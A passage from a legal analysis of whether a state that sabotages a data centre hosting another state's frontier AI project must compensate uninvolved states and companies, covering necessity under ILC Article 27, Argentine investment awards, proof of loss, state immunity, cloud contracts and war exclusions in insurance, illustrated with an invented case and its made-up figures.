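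In 1898 states could generally go to war without breaking international law, but the UN Charter now prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. A state that starts an unlawful war may have to pay even for damage that the targeting rules allow. In 1991 the Security Council held Iraq liable for direct losses that foreign governments, nationals and companies suffered from its unlawful invasion of Kuwait. If A bombed the campus without a valid claim of self-defence, E could rely on this principle even if B's army was using the building.

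The cable companies were also tied closely to Spain, which could stop their messages and give them orders. The tribunal concluded that the Manila company could not act as a neutral without violating its concession. A cloud company that rents servers to an army and thousands of other customers is usually much more independent. Its other customers are even further from the fighting, and D's health ministry did not accept the risks of war in exchange for a monopoly. The awards would apply more naturally to a company that ran a dedicated cloud for B's army.

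Both cuttings took place in Spanish waters, so neither award concerned an attack on neutral territory. The Swiss bombings are a closer precedent for the site in F. States can also choose to require payment for a lawful act of war. Under rules they adopted in 1907, a state that destroys a submarine cable between occupied and neutral territory must pay compensation when peace is made, but no equivalent rule exists for data centres.

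Abuwasel's prediction may still prove right in practice. A tribunal heard the British companies' claims only because Britain took them up and the United States had agreed to arbitration. A company that lost servers or data in the Gulf would need a similar agreement, or a claims body like those states have set up after some wars. Amazon also can't present itself as a neutral company, as the cable owners did, because its own government was at war with Iran.

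## Whether Article 27 creates a duty to compensate

The British cable companies got nothing for their repairs because the US Navy had a right to cut the cables. A similar problem arises in peacetime if State A breaks an obligation to an outsider and successfully pleads necessity. A has committed no wrong, but the outsider has still lost money. Article 27 of the ILC Articles expressly leaves open who should bear that loss.

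### What the text leaves open

Under Article 27, relying on a circumstance precluding wrongfulness is "without prejudice" to two things:

- compliance with the obligation, "if and to the extent that" the circumstance no longer exists;
- "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the act in question".

In law, "without prejudice" means that an issue is left open, so neither A nor the outsider can cite Article 27 as proof of whether A must pay.

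The International Law Commission deliberately left the issue open. It explains in its commentary that the excuses cover too wide a range of situations for one detailed rule on compensation. Requiring A to pay B for the losses from a lawful countermeasure would be odd, for example, because those losses are how a countermeasure puts pressure on B. D's position is different because it has done nothing wrong. The Commission worried that without the possibility of compensation, a state might "shift the burden of the defence of its own interests" to an innocent third state. It calls the reservation "a proper condition, in certain cases" for relying on an excuse, but it does not identify the cases.

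The commentary is clearer about who would pay. Under it, the state that invokes the excuse should agree with each affected state on whether it will pay and how much. It contains no rule for cases where they can't agree, and disagreement is quite likely here because A may believe it saved D from a disaster while D may doubt there was any danger.

Any payment would cover only "material loss", which the Commission describes as narrower than the term "damage" elsewhere in the Articles. Reparation for a wrongful act covers moral as well as material damage, so the narrower phrase probably excludes the affront to a state whose sovereignty A has violated. F's main complaint is that a foreign government shut down a facility on F's territory. If F lost little money, even a firm duty to compensate might bring it almost nothing. D could more easily show a material loss, such as the cost of extra hospital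 staff during the ten days. The commentary also refers to loss suffered by "any State directly affected", so E can't be sure that its operator's lost rent would count.

### When Article 27 matters

Article 27 does not apply to most harm to outsiders. What A owes them depends on whether it broke an obligation to them and, if so, whether necessity excuses the breach.

| A's position towards the outsider | What A owes | Example |
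|---|---|---|
| No breach | Nothing | The chip vendor in E loses later orders |
| Breach without an excuse | Full reparation | D's hospitals can't treat patients, so A's plea of necessity against D fails |
| Breach excused by necessity | Unsettled | A violates F's sovereignty to stop a proven danger and does F little harm |

If A broke no obligation, it needs no excuse, so Article 27 doesn't apply. For example, if C has no right that protects its bank's fees, it can ask A for a goodwill payment, but it can't claim compensation for an excused breach.

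If A broke an obligation and has no excuse, the outsider doesn't need Article 27. Article 31 already entitles it to full reparation, including compensation under Article 36, so if it relied on Article 27 it would be claiming less than it is owed.

Article 27 therefore matters only where necessity succeeds against the outsider. Because that plea fails if the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the other state, the worst harm falls under full reparation instead. The losses left for Article 27 are less severe, but they can still be expensive. D's ministry might spend millions on recovering its records even if its health system never came close to failure. D's best route to payment is to show that the act seriously impaired an essential interest, which would defeat the plea and entitle D to full reparation.

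### Arguments for and against a duty

D did not create the danger, had no say in the decision and lost something so that A could protect itself. If D also has to bear the cost, A has in effect used D's property for its own defence without paying for it. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), which heard a claim by an American gas company, similarly objected that without compensation, the other state or its investors would bear the entire cost of protecting Argentina's essential interests. A duty to pay would also give A a financial reason to choose a less harmful method.

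The CMS tribunal also appealed to domestic law, claiming that legal systems generally allow a person to sacrifice someone else's right in an emergency but require payment afterwards. The tribunal gave no examples, but some exist. Section 904 of the German Civil Code requires an owner to tolerate interference that is necessary to avert a much greater harm, and lets the owner claim compensation. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), an American court made a shipowner pay for damage to a dock, although the crew had acted prudently in keeping the ship tied there during a storm. A principle that most legal systems share can become part of international law, but a tribunal would need to survey far more than two countries to establish one.

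An unjust enrichment argument is strongest when the acting state takes something it can use, such as a neutral ship's cargo of food. It is weaker for sabotage, because A gains nothing from the loss of D's records. The sabotage does make A safer, but if B's project threatened everyone, D is safer too. It might then be fairer for all the states that A protected to share the cost, though no existing rule provides for this.

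A's duty to pay also depends heavily on whether necessity is a justification, which makes an act lawful, or an excuse in the strict sense, which leaves the act wrongful but spares the state the consequences. If necessity is an excuse, it is easier to argue that A is spared some consequences but must still pay. *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, treats necessity as a justification, because most states that support the plea classify it that way.

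On that view A has acted lawfully, and a duty to pay needs its own legal basis. Governments often harm others by lawful acts and don't normally have to pay for it. Austria warned during the drafting that a vague clause on compensation could weaken the excuses themselves. A duty could also discourage a poorer state from acting even when its action was the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Slovakia accepted that fairness required compensation, but warned that states might start "buying" their way out of their obligations. This is a particular risk with AI, because the states most able to sabotage a frontier project are also likely to be rich enough to treat compensation as a minor expense. The risk is a good reason not to let payment replace the other conditions for necessity, though it doesn't make payment wrong.

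### How tribunals split after Argentina's crisis

Most of the case law comes from Argentina's 2001–2002 financial crisis. Argentina had promised foreign investors in its gas industry that it would calculate tariffs in US dollars and adjust them for American inflation. It suspended the adjustments in 2000 and converted the tariffs to pesos in January 2002, shortly before the peso lost most of its value. Several investors brought claims under investment treaties, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

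*CMS* and *LG&E v. Argentina* make the best comparison. Both claimants were American companies with shares in Argentine gas businesses, both relied on the same treaty, and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both three-member tribunals. The tribunals still disagreed about necessity and compensation.

CMS owned a little under 30% of a gas transport company. The tribunal in its case rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded CMS $133.2 million as ordinary compensation for Argentina's breach of the treaty. The tribunal added that Argentina would have owed compensation even if the plea had succeeded, because Article 27 "establishes the appropriate rule of international law on this issue". It did not need to decide this point once it had rejected the plea.

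LG&E had minority stakes in three gas distributors. In October 2006, its tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, accepted that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. It held that losses during that period "should be borne by the investor". The tribunal observed that Article 27 does not specify whether a state must pay, so it decided the question under Article XI of the treaty, which allows measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests (Kurtz 2007).

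ICSID's *Award* (2007) puts LG&E's lost dividends between August 2000 and February 2005 at $79.7 million. The tribunal subtracted $28.8 million for the period of necessity and added $6.5 million in interest, which left $57.4 million. The $28.8 million, more than a third of the loss, is the most useful figure for Article 27 because LG&E would have received it if a successful plea of necessity still required payment.

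#### Doubts about both decisions

A three-member committee reviewed the CMS award in 2007. According to ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Co. v. República de Argentina* (2007), one member was James Crawford, the Commission's former special rapporteur. The committee corrected the tribunal's reading of Article 27, describing the article as a reservation and not a rule requiring payment. But it could not overturn an award even for a manifest error of law, as IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* points out. It annulled only the tribunal's ruling on a separate treaty clause, so the $133.2 million award stood. *Investment Tribunals* is therefore wrong to list the Article 27 error among the reasons for annulment.

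Sloane, drawing on the lawyer David Caron, warns that the ILC Articles look so much like a treaty that tribunals are tempted to apply their wording directly, without checking whether custom supports it. The tribunal's mistake is an example of this. Article 27 is especially unsuited to being applied this way, because the ILC deliberately worded it to leave open whether compensation is owed.

As *Investment Tribunals* argues, the LG&E tribunal's reasoning was circular. It held that Argentina owed nothing because necessity excludes wrongfulness, but the dispute was about whether a state must pay even when its act is not wrongful.

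The decision also rested mainly on Article XI of the treaty. A committee that later reviewed another Argentine case, *Sempra*, thought that a state owes no compensation when such a treaty clause applies, but that the general plea of necessity does not rule compensation out. Unless A has a similar clause in a treaty with D or F, it can't safely rely on *LG&E* to avoid paying them.

#### Other awards

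The tribunals in *Sempra* and *Enron* said that if the parties couldn't agree on compensation, the tribunal would have to determine it. They did not explain where that power came from, and both had already rejected Argentina's necessity plea. Review committees later annulled both awards. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the annulments prolonged the uncertainty about how to interpret necessity clauses in treaties.

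The tribunal in *EDF v. Argentina* went furthest in the investor's favour by treating a return to the earlier situation, or compensation, as one of the requirements of the necessity plea. Argentina complained that the tribunal had invented this requirement, but the review committee replied that it was inherent in necessity because the plea is only temporary.

*Investment Tribunals* disputes the *EDF* tribunal's reasoning with the example of a state that must deliver ten tonnes of rice every month and is excused by an emergency from March to July. The state must deliver again in August because the excuse has ended, but that is no reason to make it pay for the five missed deliveries, since its obligation was to deliver rice, not to "deliver rice or pay compensation". The duty to resume and the duty to pay are separate, and the *EDF* tribunal established only the first. This criticism seems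 right, but a tribunal hearing a claim against A could still follow *EDF*.

In *Urbaser v. Argentina*, the tribunal accepted the plea of necessity. It awarded no damages, but mainly because it held the investors responsible for the failure of their investment, so the case gives little guidance on Article 27. In *South American Silver v. Bolivia* (2018), the tribunal decided that necessity could not excuse Bolivia from paying for property it had expropriated. But the ordinary rules on expropriation already require payment, and A has not expropriated D's records by making them unavailable for ten days.

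A treaty can also specify whether compensation is due. The tribunal in *BG Group v. Argentina* thought that the investment treaty between Britain and Argentina could itself require compensation for emergency measures. States negotiating limits on AI could include a clause requiring any state that shuts down a shared data centre in an emergency to compensate the other users. Such a clause would protect D and F much better than Article 27 does.

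### Whether custom contains the duty

Without a treaty, D would probably have to show that customary international law requires compensation. There is little evidence that it does. *Investment Tribunals* reports that just over a dozen of nearly 200 states have expressed any view on the matter.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accepted that necessity may give rise to a duty to pay | Germany, Russia, Britain |
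| Acknowledged the duty in court | Hungary, Slovakia |
| Rejected the duty | France, Chile, Argentina, Zimbabwe |
| Endorsed Article 27 without taking a clear position | The Nordic countries, the Netherlands, Poland |

France rejected compensation for every kind of excuse, while Chile objected to it for necessity in particular. Argentina and Zimbabwe took their positions while defending against investors' claims, so they had a financial interest in the answer. Their statements are still relevant, since Hungary was also defending a case when it took the opposite view.

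Genuine emergencies are rare, so a tribunal might accept fewer examples of state practice than it would for an everyday rule. The chapter allows for this and still concludes that there is no customary duty to compensate. It also notes that the Commission's work leaned towards a duty. Crawford and an earlier special rapporteur, Roberto Ago, both supported one, but the Commission avoided a firm rule because there was so little practice. If A were Germany, Russia or Britain, D could at least cite A's own statement against it.

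#### Hungary's concession

The Commission's commentary gives one example of a state accepting a duty to compensate. In the Danube case, Hungary told the ICJ several times that necessity would spare it international responsibility, "though not the requirement to make appropriate compensation". The ICJ recorded this concession in its judgment but rejected Hungary's necessity plea, so it did not have to decide whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still pay compensation.

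The concession is useful to D because a state made it against its own financial interest. But Hungary was offering to pay its treaty partner, which had already spent money on a joint project, and said nothing about a state like D that has no connection with the dispute. Hungary may also have hoped that an offer to pay would make its plea look more reasonable.

#### Older cases

Supporters of a duty cite several older disputes, and two of them involve harm to a neutral country. In 1795 the British navy seized the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying rice to Bordeaux. Britain paid the invoice price plus 10%, but the owner wanted what the cargo would have fetched in France. Britain argued that a threatened famine had justified the seizure. William Pinkney, one of five commissioners who heard the claim, thought that even a real emergency would not entitle Britain to force a sale on worse terms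 than the owner could have got elsewhere. The other commissioners did not adopt his view, and the majority found that no such emergency had existed. The commission could apply "justice" and "equity" as well as law.

The *Caroline* incident of 1837 is closer to A's shutdown of the second site in F. British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The United States demanded compensation and valued the property at $5,000. Lord Ashburton, the British negotiator, drafted a reply suggesting that Britain might have paid if the boat had been an innocent passenger vessel, but he withdrew that paragraph and replaced the letter. Britain apologised but paid the owner nothing, and lawyers still disagree about whether the case concerned necessity or self-defence. Ashburton's withdrawn reasoning would give the other customers of F's data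 centre a better claim than the company renting chips to B's project.

In other cases a tribunal awarded or recommended payment, but *Investment Tribunals* finds a better explanation for it than necessity:

- Nicaragua seized two tugboats from American banana traders in 1894 to move troops. It had already agreed to let an arbitrator decide what it owed, and a separate rule requires states at war to pay for neutral property that they use.
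- Venezuela cancelled a French company's concession after Colombia claimed the same land. The umpire in 1905 could rely on fairness as well as law, and states already had to pay for expropriated property.
- Greece housed refugees in homes belonging to its Bulgarian minority. A League of Nations commission recommended compensation in 1926, but it may have been proposing a political compromise.

None of these cases firmly establishes that a state must pay after a successful plea of necessity. Because D needs a rule that obliges A to pay, the uncertainty favours A. D's argument from fairness may be more persuasive in negotiations than in court.

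### Offering to pay in advance

State A could promise compensation before anyone demands it. When it shuts down the campus, it might put money into an independently managed fund and announce that it will cover the material losses of every uninvolved state. It could also publish a general promise years earlier, without revealing which site it might attack.

In *South American Silver*, Bolivia tried to strengthen its plea of necessity by pointing to its offer to pay for property it had taken from a company protected by Bolivia's treaty with Britain. It argued that the offer showed respect for the interests of Britain and the international community, which a state pleading necessity must not seriously impair. The tribunal still did not accept necessity as a reason for failing to pay. Hungary's willingness to compensate did not save its plea in the Danube case either.

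An offer of compensation is most likely to help A where the harm is financial and A pays quickly. If A advanced enough money to keep salaries paid in C during the bank's outage, it could argue that the shutdown had not seriously impaired C's economy. But money can't undo the harm to a patient in D who dies because a doctor couldn't see an allergy record. Payment also wouldn't show that the peril was real or that A had no other way to avert it.

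Under Article 25 itself, an offer to compensate is at best evidence that A considered the outsiders and tried to limit their losses. It might also count against A by showing that A expected to harm them. A tribunal that followed *EDF* would give the offer more weight, because it would treat payment or restoration as part of the plea of necessity.

A clear public promise could give the outsiders a firmer claim than Article 27 does. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the ICJ held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound. A might therefore prefer to describe its payments as voluntary and deny any legal duty. That would avoid setting a precedent but leave D relying on A's goodwill.

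### What A must do when the danger ends

Article 27 is much firmer that A must resume complying with the obligation it set aside, to the extent that the emergency has ended. In *LG&E*, the tribunal considered the necessity to have ended on 26 April 2003. Argentina's obligations took effect again the next day, and it then had to restore the tariffs or compensate the investors.

Suppose A plans to disable the campus for ten days, but B stops the training run and admits inspectors on the fourth day. If that removes the danger, A must release the machines then, even though it had planned a longer shutdown. A would owe D and F full reparation for any further delay, provided the continued shutdown still violated their rights.

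The danger may also shrink gradually. The Commission explains that the words "to the extent" cover a partial return to compliance. If A still had good reason to keep B's chips locked but no longer needed to keep the rest of the campus offline, it would have to restore D's access to its records while the chips stayed locked.

Damage that outlasts the operation is harder to deal with. If A's software is keeping the machines shut down, A is still acting and can stop. If A broke the cooling system in a single operation, it has nothing left to stop, even though the campus may be offline for months. Under Article 14 of the ILC Articles, a completed act does not become a continuing breach just because its effects last.

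A could argue from this that necessity on the day of the attack excuses the whole outage, leaving D with only the unsettled claim for material loss. D would reply that a state that expected the attack to cause months of damage can't call it the only way to gain a few days. D could add that such a long outage seriously impaired its health service. If so, the plea of necessity fails and A owes full reparation from the first day.

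## Calculating, claiming and collecting the loss

Even if State A owes the outsiders money, either as full reparation or under some duty to cover material loss, they still have to prove what the outage cost them, and the companies among them usually need a government to make the claim. This can take years, and in the meantime customers, cloud operators and insurers bear the losses.

### What an outage costs

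Restitution comes before compensation, so A must first release any machines that its software has locked. If the records are gone and nobody has a copy, A must pay compensation instead. Compensation also covers the loss of use while the machines were locked.

The cost of restoring systems is the easiest loss to prove, because engineers invoice for their work. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, reasonable spending on repairs and on limiting the damage is recoverable. A government may find it harder to recover the cost of its own staff. In the *M/V "Saiga"* case (1999), Guinea had wrongfully seized a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea awarded repair costs and lost hire fees, but nothing for the hours that Saint Vincent's officials had spent on the matter, because such work was part of their normal functions.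 State D could therefore claim for outside data-recovery specialists more easily than for its civil servants' ordinary salaries.

Lost data seldom has a market price, so a tribunal could value it by the cost of recreating it. The ICJ did something similar in the *Corfu Channel* case when it awarded Britain the cost of replacing a destroyer wrecked by mines in Albanian waters. D's ministry might rebuild its records from paper files and hospitals' local copies. Records that nobody can recreate are much harder to value.

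A claim for the lost profits of State C's bank would have to deduct from its lost revenue any costs the bank saved during the outage, and leave out payments that customers only postponed. A new company would have less evidence of lost profits than an established bank, which can use its past accounts. In *Asian Agricultural Products v. Sri Lanka* (1990), a Hong Kong company won compensation for a shrimp farm destroyed in a military operation but nothing for future profits, because the farm had barely started trading. An AI start-up on the campus could have the same problem.

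Injury to patients would also count. If patients died because doctors couldn't reach their records, D could claim for their families' grief and lost support. Article 27 mentions only material loss, so it probably wouldn't cover the grief.

### Direct and remote losses

A loss does not qualify for compensation just because it would not have happened without the sabotage. If the bank's payments fail, a restaurant may lose customers and then cancel an order with a farmer. Tribunals stop awarding compensation at some point along this chain. The Commission's commentary notes that tribunals ask whether a loss was direct, foreseeable or proximate, and that it can matter whether the state deliberately caused the harm.

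The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. It applied this test in February 2022, when it decided how much Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for invading it and occupying part of its territory between 1998 and 2003. Congo asked for more than $11 billion. The court awarded $325 million:

- $225 million for harm to people;
- $40 million for damage to property;
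- $60 million for natural resources.

About half of Congo's claim, some $5.7 billion, was for damage to its economy as a whole. The court rejected that part because Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link to Uganda's conduct. The court also rejected a claim of about $97 million for the state electricity company, for which it expected the Congolese government to have better evidence. C would therefore do better to submit the bank's own accounts than an economist's estimate of the harm to C's economy.

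The court did, however, accept that war makes evidence hard to collect, and it awarded overall sums within the range that the available evidence suggested. A tribunal might be less forgiving of gaps in the evidence about a ten-day outage, since data centres normally keep detailed logs. But E's operator would hold most of those logs, so C and D might need its help.

The UN Compensation Commission (UNCC) applied a similar test on a much larger scale. The Security Council created it in 1991 to handle claims over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and limited it to "direct" losses. These did not always involve physical damage, and one panel compensated businesses that had lost trade even though their property was intact and they had kept operating. But the UNCC excluded losses that resulted only from the UN's trade embargo on Iraq. By analogy, if B's government kept the campus closed for an extra month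 to investigate the attack, A could argue that the extra losses resulted from B's decision. C would reply that an investigation was a foreseeable result of sabotage.

Claims for losses suffered by a customer's own customers are the most likely to fail. In *Trail Smelter*, a tribunal made Canada pay for damage that a smelter's fumes had done to land in the United States. It refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too indirect, remote and uncertain. A tribunal would probably reject the restaurant's and the farmer's claims for the same reason. After NotPetya, customers of the infected companies lost roughly four times as much as the companies reported losing, so this limit could leave most of the economic harm uncompensated.

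A second cause does not normally reduce what A owes. If the operator's poorly designed cooling system made the outage longer, A would still owe D for the whole outage, unless D was also at fault. D would only have to prove that A's shutdown caused its loss, but this can be difficult even after an open attack. For example, the link between the AWS damage and the Gulf banks' outages is uncertain. A bank seeking compensation would need records showing that its failed system ran in a damaged zone.

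### Customers without backups

A customer that kept no backup may recover less. Under Article 39, a tribunal takes account of any "wilful or negligent" conduct by the victim that contributed to the injury. The Commission's commentary describes this as a lack of due care for one's own property or rights. If the bank was careless, C's claim on its behalf shrinks too, because a state should not recover more for a company than the company itself could recover.

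Keeping a second copy is ordinary care because it also protects against fires and software faults. This holds even if, as D might object, nobody expects a health ministry to prepare for sabotage by a foreign government. A tribunal would probably look at what similar organisations do and what D's own rules required. Any reduction should cover only the part of the loss that a backup would have prevented. D could still recover the cost of moving to another site, because it would have had to move even with a backup.

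Victims also can't recover losses that they could reasonably have avoided once the damage had begun, although failing to avoid them isn't itself a wrong. On 3 March 2026, two days after the first strike, AWS was advising its Middle East customers to back up their data and consider moving work elsewhere, according to The Nation Thailand's *Drones strike three AWS data centres in UAE and Bahrain*. A customer that could have left Bahrain but stayed until the second zone failed would have a weaker claim for its lost data than one that local law prevented from moving its data abroad.

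In the invented case, the campus stops all at once, so D would have no time to make a copy unless A gave a warning. D's conduct afterwards would matter only if it had another way to restore its services and delayed using it.

### The figures in the invented case

The following figures, in millions of dollars, are made up. They assume that a company from F owns the second site, that E's operator owns the machines on the campus, and that lost revenue excludes any costs saved.

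| Claimant | Restoring systems or recovering data | Lost income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's site | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| D's ministry | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C's bank | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| E's operator | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| E's chip vendor | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| **Total** | **177** | **260** | **437** |

What A owes depends on which outsiders have rights and whether necessity excuses the breach.

| Outcome | Only F and D have rights | C and E's operator also have rights |
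|---|---|---|
| Full reparation | 92 | 237 |
| Necessity succeeds and A must pay for material loss, excluding lost income | 72 | 177 |
| Necessity succeeds and Article 27 creates no duty to pay | 0 | 0 |

The vendor has the largest loss but gets nothing in any version. State A broke no obligation that protects the vendor's future sales, and the loss depends on the vendor's customers deciding to cancel their orders.

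The dispute over rights affects the total more than the dispute over lost income does. Recognising the rights of C and E's operator adds 145 to full reparation, while excluding lost income removes at most 60. That exclusion rests on only one reading of "material loss". Lost rent is a financial loss, and Article 27 does not expressly exclude it. If a tribunal included lost income, the middle row would match the first.

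A plea of necessity can also have different results against different states. If it succeeds against F but fails against D, and Article 27 creates no duty to compensate, A owes only D's 12. The 177 is the least likely figure in the table, because harm serious enough to give C a right would probably also defeat the plea against C.

These figures exclude interest, which a tribunal can add if payment is late. They also exclude any amount for the affront to F's sovereignty, for which a court's declaration that A acted unlawfully may be a sufficient remedy.

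### Which state can claim

D can claim for its ministry's loss directly. C and E would have to use diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim for injury to one of its nationals or companies. The company can't force its government to do this. C might decide that good relations with A matter more than the bank's 45 million, or settle for 10 million. The Commission's 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection recommend that a government pass on what it receives, but do not clearly require it.

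Normally an injured company must first try the courts of the state it blames. The 2006 draft makes an exception if the company had no relevant connection with that state. This would help C's bank, which had never done business in A.

A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. In *Barcelona Traction*, this meant that Belgium, the shareholders' state, could not bring Canada's claim even though Canada had stopped pursuing it. Under the 2006 draft, a different state would count as the company's state of nationality only in narrow circumstances, such as when the company does no substantial business where it is incorporated and foreigners control and run it from a single other country.

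This rule could remove the largest successful claim in the invented case. Cloud companies often run foreign sites through local subsidiaries. If E's operator owned the campus through a subsidiary incorporated in B, the damaged company would be B's national and E generally couldn't claim for its loss. The maximum under full reparation would fall from 237 to 137. B could try to claim that 100, but A would answer that its countermeasure was lawful towards B.

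The ICJ can hear C's claim only if both A and C have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state planning covert sabotage has little reason to accept it. Without a court, C would have to negotiate. If A had broken an obligation to C, C could also take countermeasures.

### Suing State A in a national court

The bank might try to avoid all this by suing A in C's courts, but state immunity would usually stop it. Under this rule, one country's courts do not judge another state's official acts. Most courts allow claims about a foreign state's commercial dealings, but sabotage by an intelligence agency is not one of those. In 2012 the ICJ held that Germany kept its immunity in Italian courts even for grave crimes during the Second World War.

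Many countries also make an exception for injury or property damage on their own territory, but it is poorly suited to remote sabotage. A 2004 UN convention, which is not yet in force, would limit the exception to cases where the person responsible was in the country at the time. The convention's exception would also cover only death, personal injury and damage to tangible property, so the loss from an undamaged chip that sat idle for ten days might not qualify.

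Courts have disagreed about whether victims can sue a foreign state for hacking from abroad. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a US appeals court dismissed a claim by an American whose computer Ethiopia had allegedly infected with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place outside the United States. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed a Saudi dissident to continue his claim against Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. He relied on an exception to state immunity for personal injury, which a bank could not use.

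Winning a judgment would not guarantee payment either. Embassies, military equipment and other property that serves a government purpose are generally immune from seizure. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that immunity can limit which assets a company can reach even after it wins an arbitration against a state.

Hickey and colleagues focus mainly on claims against the state that hosts a data centre, which may be a more promising target. Under many investment treaties, the host owes foreign investors "full protection and security", meaning that it must take reasonable care to protect their property. If B had ignored specific warnings about the campus, E's operator might claim against B under a treaty between B and E. It would have to show that B was careless, which the attack alone would not prove. They add that national security exceptions may limit such claims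 during hostilities.

### Proving who carried out the sabotage

An outsider must also prove that A was responsible. The ICJ sets a high standard of proof for serious accusations. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship in 1988. The mine matched others that Iran had laid, but the court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The court might also find code that resembles A's earlier malware inconclusive, especially since another state could copy that malware.

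*Corfu Channel* offers some help to claimants who lack direct proof. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court let it rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the area and the evidence there. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned passing ships. D could ask for similar treatment if the crucial evidence were on government servers in A. However, the court warned that control of territory does not by itself prove responsibility. Hackers can also route an attack through a country without its government's knowledge.

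Intelligence agencies may know who carried out the sabotage but refuse to reveal how they know. A tribunal would want to see the evidence behind a public accusation such as the American and British statements on NotPetya.

A's own defence may solve the problem. To excuse the shutdown as a countermeasure or plead necessity, A would normally have to explain what it did and why. If it denies involvement, it cannot easily argue that the operation was the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders will therefore find it hardest to claim against a state that stays silent and never appears before a court.

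### What cloud contracts cover

While governments argue, a customer can claim under its contract with the operator. Cloud companies usually promise a minimum level of availability and discount the bill with "service credits" if they miss it. AWS's standard terms for its main computing service offer a credit of up to 100% of the affected charges when monthly availability falls below 95%. Ten days offline in a 30-day month leaves availability at about 67%, so the customer would reach the top rate.

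Even a full credit may cover little of the loss. If C's bank paid $300,000 a month for the affected service, it would get back at most $300,000 of its $45 million loss. Standard cloud contracts often make credits the customer's only remedy for downtime and cap the operator's total liability.

The operator may not owe even the credit if its contract has a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. According to Hickey and colleagues, much depends on whether the clause lists events such as war or government action. A general clause may require the operator to show that it could not have foreseen the disruption. An operator that kept working in an area where conditions were deteriorating, without a contingency plan, would have a weaker case.

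If the sabotage is covert and nobody can show that A attacked the campus, the failure may look like the operator's own mistake. The operator would then have as much interest as C in proving A's involvement.

Abuwasel bases the prediction that cloud companies will owe refunds on a Dubai case about a charter flight. The courts treated the flight as a promise to achieve a result, not merely to take care, and found the disruption foreseeable because the parties had made the contract during the war in Yemen. That second finding would be harder to apply to a cloud contract signed years before the 2026 strikes. Even a full refund would not replace the customer's lost revenue.

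Neither Abuwasel nor Hickey and colleagues cite a lawsuit over the 2026 strikes, so they are predicting how courts will divide the loss. The permanent loss of data, which AWS confirmed in September, could lead to lawsuits. According to The Times of Israel, AWS says it tried every option to restore the data. It could also point to its repeated advice to customers to leave. Customers might reply that they had paid for a service that was supposed to survive the loss of a zone.

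### War exclusions in insurance

Insurance can pay faster than a foreign government, but many policies exclude war. In the leading dispute over a state's cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed on its property insurance for damage from NotPetya. Merck put its loss at $1.4 billion, above the earlier estimate of $870 million. Its insurers relied on a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

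A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some involvement of military action and did not cover an attack on a non-military company that sold accounting software and on its customers. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could decide the case. The ruling helps a bank with a similar policy, but courts elsewhere need not follow it.

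Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. A ten-day outage at one campus would probably not impair B that badly. If it did, the bank's insurance claim could be weak. One of the market's model clauses preserves cover for computers outside the impaired country, but the bank's systems were in B.

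The model clauses also give weight to whether the government of the country where the computers are blames another state. If B publicly accused A, that could help C's claim against A but also give the bank's insurer a reason not to pay.

Drone strikes fit traditional war exclusions much more easily than malware does. Abuwasel recommends separate war-risk insurance for companies in conflict zones, but warns that underwriters often contest claims under it.

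### Voluntary payments

States often pay for harm to foreigners without admitting that they were legally required to. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million for the people killed and injured, and agreed later that year to pay $28 million for the building. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris across Canadian territory. Canada had claimed about twice that amount, counting only the reasonable costs of finding and removing the debris.

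The satellite settlement is a useful model for F and D, whose losses are mostly recovery costs that they can document. A could pay those costs without conceding that it had violated anyone's sovereignty. The bank's lost revenue would be harder to include, because A could dispute both the amount and C's right to claim it.

### Claims commissions

When an attack harms thousands of people, states sometimes create a body to handle all the claims together. The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion. It paid individuals fixed sums for common losses, which avoided a separate trial for each claim. A commission for cloud customers could work similarly, using the operator's logs to confirm who was offline and for how long.

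The UNCC succeeded largely because the Security Council had ordered Iraq, which had just lost the war, to pay a share of its oil revenue into a compensation fund. Even so, the last payment came only in January 2022. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission had no such fund. In 2009 it awarded Eritrea about $164 million and Ethiopia about $174 million for violations connected with their war, and neither state paid.

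In 2023 Ukraine's supporters created the Register of Damage for Ukraine through the Council of Europe. It collects claims and evidence but cannot decide or pay the claims. In December 2025 more than 30 states and the European Union signed a convention to establish a commission that would decide how much Russia owes. Russia has not agreed to pay, and the use of its frozen assets remains disputed.

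The register covers only damage within Ukraine's internationally recognised territory. A Ukrainian company that lost its internet connection in the Viasat attack might therefore be eligible, but the German wind-turbine company Enercon would not be eligible for its losses in Germany. If states created a similar register for B's territory, D could argue that its records were damaged on the campus there, and A would reply that the harm occurred in D's hospitals. The founding document would need to specify which location counts.

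### Gulf states' claims against Iran

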